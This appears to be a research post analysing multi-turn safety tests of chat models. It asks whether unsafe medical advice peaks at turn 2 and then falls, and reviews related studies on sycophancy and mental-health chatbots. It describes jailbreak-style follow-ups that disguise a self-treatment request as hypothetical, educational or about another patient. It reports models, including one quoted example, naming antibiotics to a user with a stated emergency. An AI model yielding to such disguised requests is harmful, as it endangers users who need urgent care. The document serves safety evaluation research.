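| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25.8% | 91.2% | 86.4% | 42 of 456 (9%) |

Grok and the two Claude models account for nearly two-thirds of the net fall, and only Grok ended below its starting rate. Llama's rate didn't change, although 33 of its conversations stopped being unsafe and another 33 became unsafe.

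The peak appeared in more than one run. Jamil and Schmitt had earlier collected replies from seven of the models under less uniform settings, and they published how much each rate changed when they repeated the work. The earlier rates, worked out from those changes, also fell between turns 2 and 3 for all seven models, by about 4 to 17 points.

### What the design rules out

The researchers fixed every user message in advance, so the adversary could not have weakened. No conversation stopped at a failure, so the fall in the average can't come from the conversations most prone to failure dropping out. Regression to the mean may explain some of the 495 individual recoveries, because they come from a group selected for being unsafe at turn 2, but it doesn't explain a fall across all 4,000 conversations.

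Judge error is harder to rule out. Two physicians labelled 400 of the conversations, and the judge, GPT-4o, agreed with their final labels on 94.3% of replies. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.895. Agreement was 93.2% at both turn 2 and turn 3, but the judge could still have made different kinds of error at each turn.

The published counts limit how much those errors could matter. The judge made 27 errors at each of the two turns. Over all three turns, it missed 51 unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 10. Even if the errors were distributed in the most misleading way these totals allow, they would produce a false fall of 28 replies out of 400, or 7 points, which is less than the 10 points measured. The physicians also found 46 recoveries after an unsafe turn 2, compared with the judge's 40, although the two agreed on only 33 of them.

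Several of the rival explanations account for the rise in unsafe answers but not the fall. If every push wore the models down further, unsafe answers should have peaked at turn 3. Dilution is an unlikely cause of either change, since the conversations were short and the researchers supplied no system prompt whose influence could fade.

The view that a model's earlier replies influence its later ones fits the individual conversations better. After an unsafe reply at turn 2, the next reply was unsafe 74% of the time, compared with only 12% after a safe one. The gap exists within single models too (35% and 2% for Grok, 88% and 64% for Gemini). But some scenarios are harder than others, which would produce a gap even if the replies had no influence on each other. A pull toward consistency also can't explain why so many more conversations switched from unsafe to safe than the reverse.

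### Did the questions get easier?

Jamil and Schmitt used seven kinds of follow-up, each about equally often at turn 2 and turn 3. The largest differences were for questions about alternative treatments, which appear in 72 scenarios at turn 2 and 99 at turn 3, and hypothetical questions, which appear in 72 at turn 2 and 52 at turn 3. The unsafe rates below cover only conversations that began with a safe reply.

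| Kind of follow-up | Scenarios at turn 2 | Scenarios at turn 3 | Unsafe at turn 2 | Unsafe at turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What someone with similar symptoms took | 70 | 72 | 79.9% | 52.8% |
| Educational | 75 | 74 | 75.5% | 48.4% |
| Hypothetical | 72 | 52 | 68.6% | 51.9% |
| About another patient | 67 | 64 | 62.6% | 48.0% |
| Alternative treatment | 72 | 99 | 39.8% | 42.0% |
| Dose, frequency or duration | 72 | 78 | 34.3% | 40.3% |
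| What to ask for at a pharmacy | 72 | 61 | 21.5% | 19.9% |

The change in the mix of questions explains none of the fall. In these conversations, the overall unsafe rate fell from 53.7% at turn 2 to 43.3% at turn 3. If each kind of question had kept its turn-2 rate and only the mix had changed, the turn-3 rate would have been 53.8%.

All of the fall comes from the first four kinds, which disguise the request as curiosity or as a question about someone else. Their combined unsafe rate dropped from 72% to 50%. The rate for the three practical kinds went from 32% to 35%, and the small rises for alternatives and doses could be chance.

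Unsafe answers may have fallen because the models recognised the second disguised question as another attempt to get the same answer. In one conversation, a user with an infection spreading from a tooth into the neck asked Claude Opus 4.6 which antibiotic to take. Claude refused and told them to go to an emergency room. The user then asked the same thing "hypothetically", and Claude listed several drugs. When the user asked what a dentist would give another patient, Claude answered, "You're asking the same question a third way", and refused. Nicholls and colleagues similarly found that, in a much longer conversation about delusions, two of the five models intervened more strongly when given more of the history.

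Another possibility is that the models had less left to disclose. The disguised questions often ask for the name of a drug, which the model may already have given at turn 2. A question about a dose, a substitute or a pharmacy more often asks for something new. That would explain why only the disguised questions became safer. But models sometimes repeat themselves. In another published example, GPT-5.4 named the same antibiotic at both turns, and the judge labelled both replies unsafe. A test of how much this matters would use the same kind of question at turn 3 and compare replies with and without a drug name already in the conversation.

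The wording may also differ between the two positions. Jamil and Schmitt give one example of a correction from the physicians' review. The third message originally asked what treatment doctors normally use for a urinary or kidney infection. The corrected version added confusion, chills and severe flank pain, which are signs of an emergency and could well make a model more cautious. If reviewers added such details to third messages more often than to second ones, the third messages would be easier to refuse. The researchers did not randomise the order of the follow-ups, so their data can't separate the effect of position from that of wording. The earlier set of replies has the same problem because it used the same messages in the same order.

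### Would refusing be a return to the default?

Most chat models would probably answer an ordinary medical question, such as which antibiotic doctors typically use for a sinus infection, if it were sent on its own, so answering would be their default. The answer is unsafe here only because the user has already described an emergency and promised to take whatever the model names. A model that refuses a disguised question like this at turn 3 may therefore be moving away from its default because it is taking more account of the history. Jamil and Schmitt suggest that models fail when they take too little account of the intent stated at turn 1, though they say their test doesn't identify the mechanism.

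A return to the 26.4% rate of unsafe answers at turn 1 wouldn't show whether the model has recovered either, because the opening message asks for medicine directly and the later ones don't. The right comparison is a single message, sent in a new conversation, that contains the symptoms, the plan to self-treat and the follow-up question.

A three-turn conversation also provides only one measurement after the peak. If the rate kept falling by 10 points a turn, it would drop below its starting level at turn 6. Or it could level off at 50%, or rise again when the user asked for something new. The three measurements are consistent with all of these outcomes, and with an equilibrium that the models overshot at turn 2.

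Even if the model went back to refusing for good, the user would still have the unsafe advice it gave earlier. In its last reply to the user with the tooth infection, Claude pointed out that it had already named the antibiotics. That reply is labeled "safe", although the user could scroll up and read the names. Of the 1,532 conversations with a safe reply at turn 3, 564 (37%) contained unsafe advice from an earlier turn. The most relevant figure for the user's safety is the share of conversations with any unsafe reply, which was 71.6%.

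### Peaks in other studies

Few other studies report a peak followed by a fall, and each of those peaks has a likely cause other than recovery.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) studies recovery directly, using 597 conversations in which master's students in Rome tried to get forbidden answers from Minerva-7B, a small Italian model. A recovery was the first safe reply after an unsafe one, and it was "temporary" if the model later gave another unsafe reply. With the smaller of two versions of Llama Guard as judge, 202 conversations contained an unsafe reply, 87 contained a recovery, and 19 contained more than one recovery. With the larger version, the counts were 193, 66 and 5.

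The two versions agreed with human verdicts only 77% and 70% of the time on whether a whole conversation was safe. If a judge misses one reply in the middle of a run of unsafe replies, the results will show a recovery that never happened. The students also tended to move to a new task once an attack had worked, so conversations that continued after an unsafe reply were not typical.

Sorokoletova and colleagues separate recoveries in which the user's message is still harmful from those in which it is harmless, a distinction other studies should copy. In their example conversation, the model recovers twice, both times in reply to a message that the judge labelled harmless. The user had apparently stopped asking for harmful content, so the model hadn't resisted anything when it recovered.

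In a larger mental health study, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran 810 conversations of up to ten turns between nine chatbots and simulated users with conditions such as depression or mania. On average, concerning behaviour increased with every turn. But when a clustering program sorted the conversations into four groups by how their scores for this behaviour changed over time, one group, labelled "recovery", had scores that rose and then fell.

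Sorting conversations by the shape of their scores can produce a group that seems to recover even if the scores vary at random. If three scores are independent and all different, the middle one is the highest a third of the time, and averaging those cases gives a clear peak. Repeating the clustering with each conversation's scores shuffled would show how large a "recovery" group to expect by chance. The scores are also noisy. Clinicians' ratings of single exchanges correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and at 0.41 with each other's. The simulated user also changed its messages during the conversation and stopped once it got a serious failure, so the model had no chance to recover in the worst conversations.

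Weilnhammer and colleagues also ran an experiment that bears more directly on recovery. They replaced the first seriously concerning reply in a conversation with a safer version and let the conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning than when the conversation continued from the original reply, and the difference did not shrink significantly over the next five turns. So a bad reply can make later replies more concerning for at least five turns, which makes quick recovery without help less likely in conversations of this kind.

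Unsafe answers can also fall because of changes in the user's messages, even when those messages are fixed in advance. In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) wrote 2,160 scripts in which a user's mental health deteriorates in stages, with three to five messages per stage, and gave them to four models. Among replies that clearly helped or harmed, the harmful share fell from 47.9% at stage 1 to 34.6% at stage 4. As the users got worse, their distress became more explicit and so easier for the models to recognise.

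At stage 5, the share of harmful replies jumped to 50.7%, mostly because the easier scripts had ended. Only the scripts about homicide have a fifth stage, and 54.7% of the clear replies across all their stages were harmful. So on average the models did slightly better at stage 5 than earlier in the same conversations. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues instead interpret the jump as a breakdown in the most extreme crises, and one of the four models, a version of Llama that people use for role-play, did get worse at that stage.

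#### A peak in stance

The best example on stance involves groups of models. *When Outputs Disperse, Does Epistemic Revision Follow?* (Arman, 2026) had five copies of a model discuss a false claim, such as that eating only lemons cures cancer, as if it were settled. All five spoke in each turn, and at turn 4 the software gave them an authoritative correction. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Flash moved briefly toward the correction and went back within two turns. Groups of GPT-4o mini moved further, then lost part of the gain.

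Here it was accuracy that peaked, so the fall is a relapse. The groups went back to what they had been saying before the correction, as we would expect if the transcript pulls the model along. This is unlikely to be a return to the model's default, because a model asked about lemons and cancer without the earlier discussion would probably reject the claim.

Arman also instructed each agent to find a flaw in the group's consensus. This made the wording of the replies more varied in both models, but only the GPT groups abandoned the false claim more often, so measuring only how much the replies changed would have missed the difference. In a sample of replies that followed the instruction, 94% of Gemini's offered a new argument for the same false conclusion, compared with 24% of GPT's.

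In Yang and colleagues' test, GPT-5.6 Luna often took back a concession within four turns, but the user's mood changed partway through the conversations, so the pressure may have eased. Tang and colleagues found that models sometimes returned to the correct position after a partial concession, and that more resistant models did so more often. But the researchers ended each conversation at the first full collapse, so their test can't show recovery from one. The late refusals in Owiredu-Ashley's ADVERSA test can't show recovery from a full collapse either.

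#### Tests with no peak

Other tests of similar length show no peak. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a three-turn medical test in Japanese with automatically generated attacks, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 to 6.5 and then to 5.5, so a partial recovery at turn 3 is not a general feature of medical conversations. In the five-turn conversations of *FIGS*, 6% of the sycophantic failures occurred in the first reply and 31% in the last, and the share rose at every turn. Huang and colleagues measured flattery and similar behaviour and had a simulated user continue 270 conversations for three more turns. When the first reply contained no violation, the violation rate rose from 25.6% at turn 2 to 31.5% at turn 4. Salmani and Lewis followed much longer conversations, to depth 101 (the assistant's 51st reply), to see whether the decline would reverse, and found that it continued.

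### A test that could show recovery

A first step would be to repeat the medical test with the two follow-ups swapped in a random half of the conversations. Some messages would need rewriting because they refer back to "that antibiotic". Each question would then appear at both turns, so its wording could no longer explain a difference between them. If the fall in unsafe answers disappeared, the peak came from the questions. With 2,000 conversations in each half, a 10-point fall would be about six times its standard error, which is large enough to detect reliably.

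If the fall remained, researchers would need longer conversations to find out whether it lasts. They could write 20 follow-ups for each scenario, all pursuing the same plan, and send them in a different random order each time without stopping early. Jamil and Schmitt suggest giving every model the same safe first reply, which would remove differences in how the models start. In some conversations, the researchers should also replace an unsafe reply at turn 2 with a refusal of the same length. If later refusals became rarer after that change, the models had been refusing partly because they had already given the unsafe advice.

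The baseline is each model's unsafe rate when the symptoms, the plan and the question arrive together in one message. A model that returns to its default should settle near that baseline and stay there while the user keeps asking. If it settles lower, the conversation has made it more cautious. Physicians who check the judge's labels should separately mark any refusal that refers the user to earlier advice.
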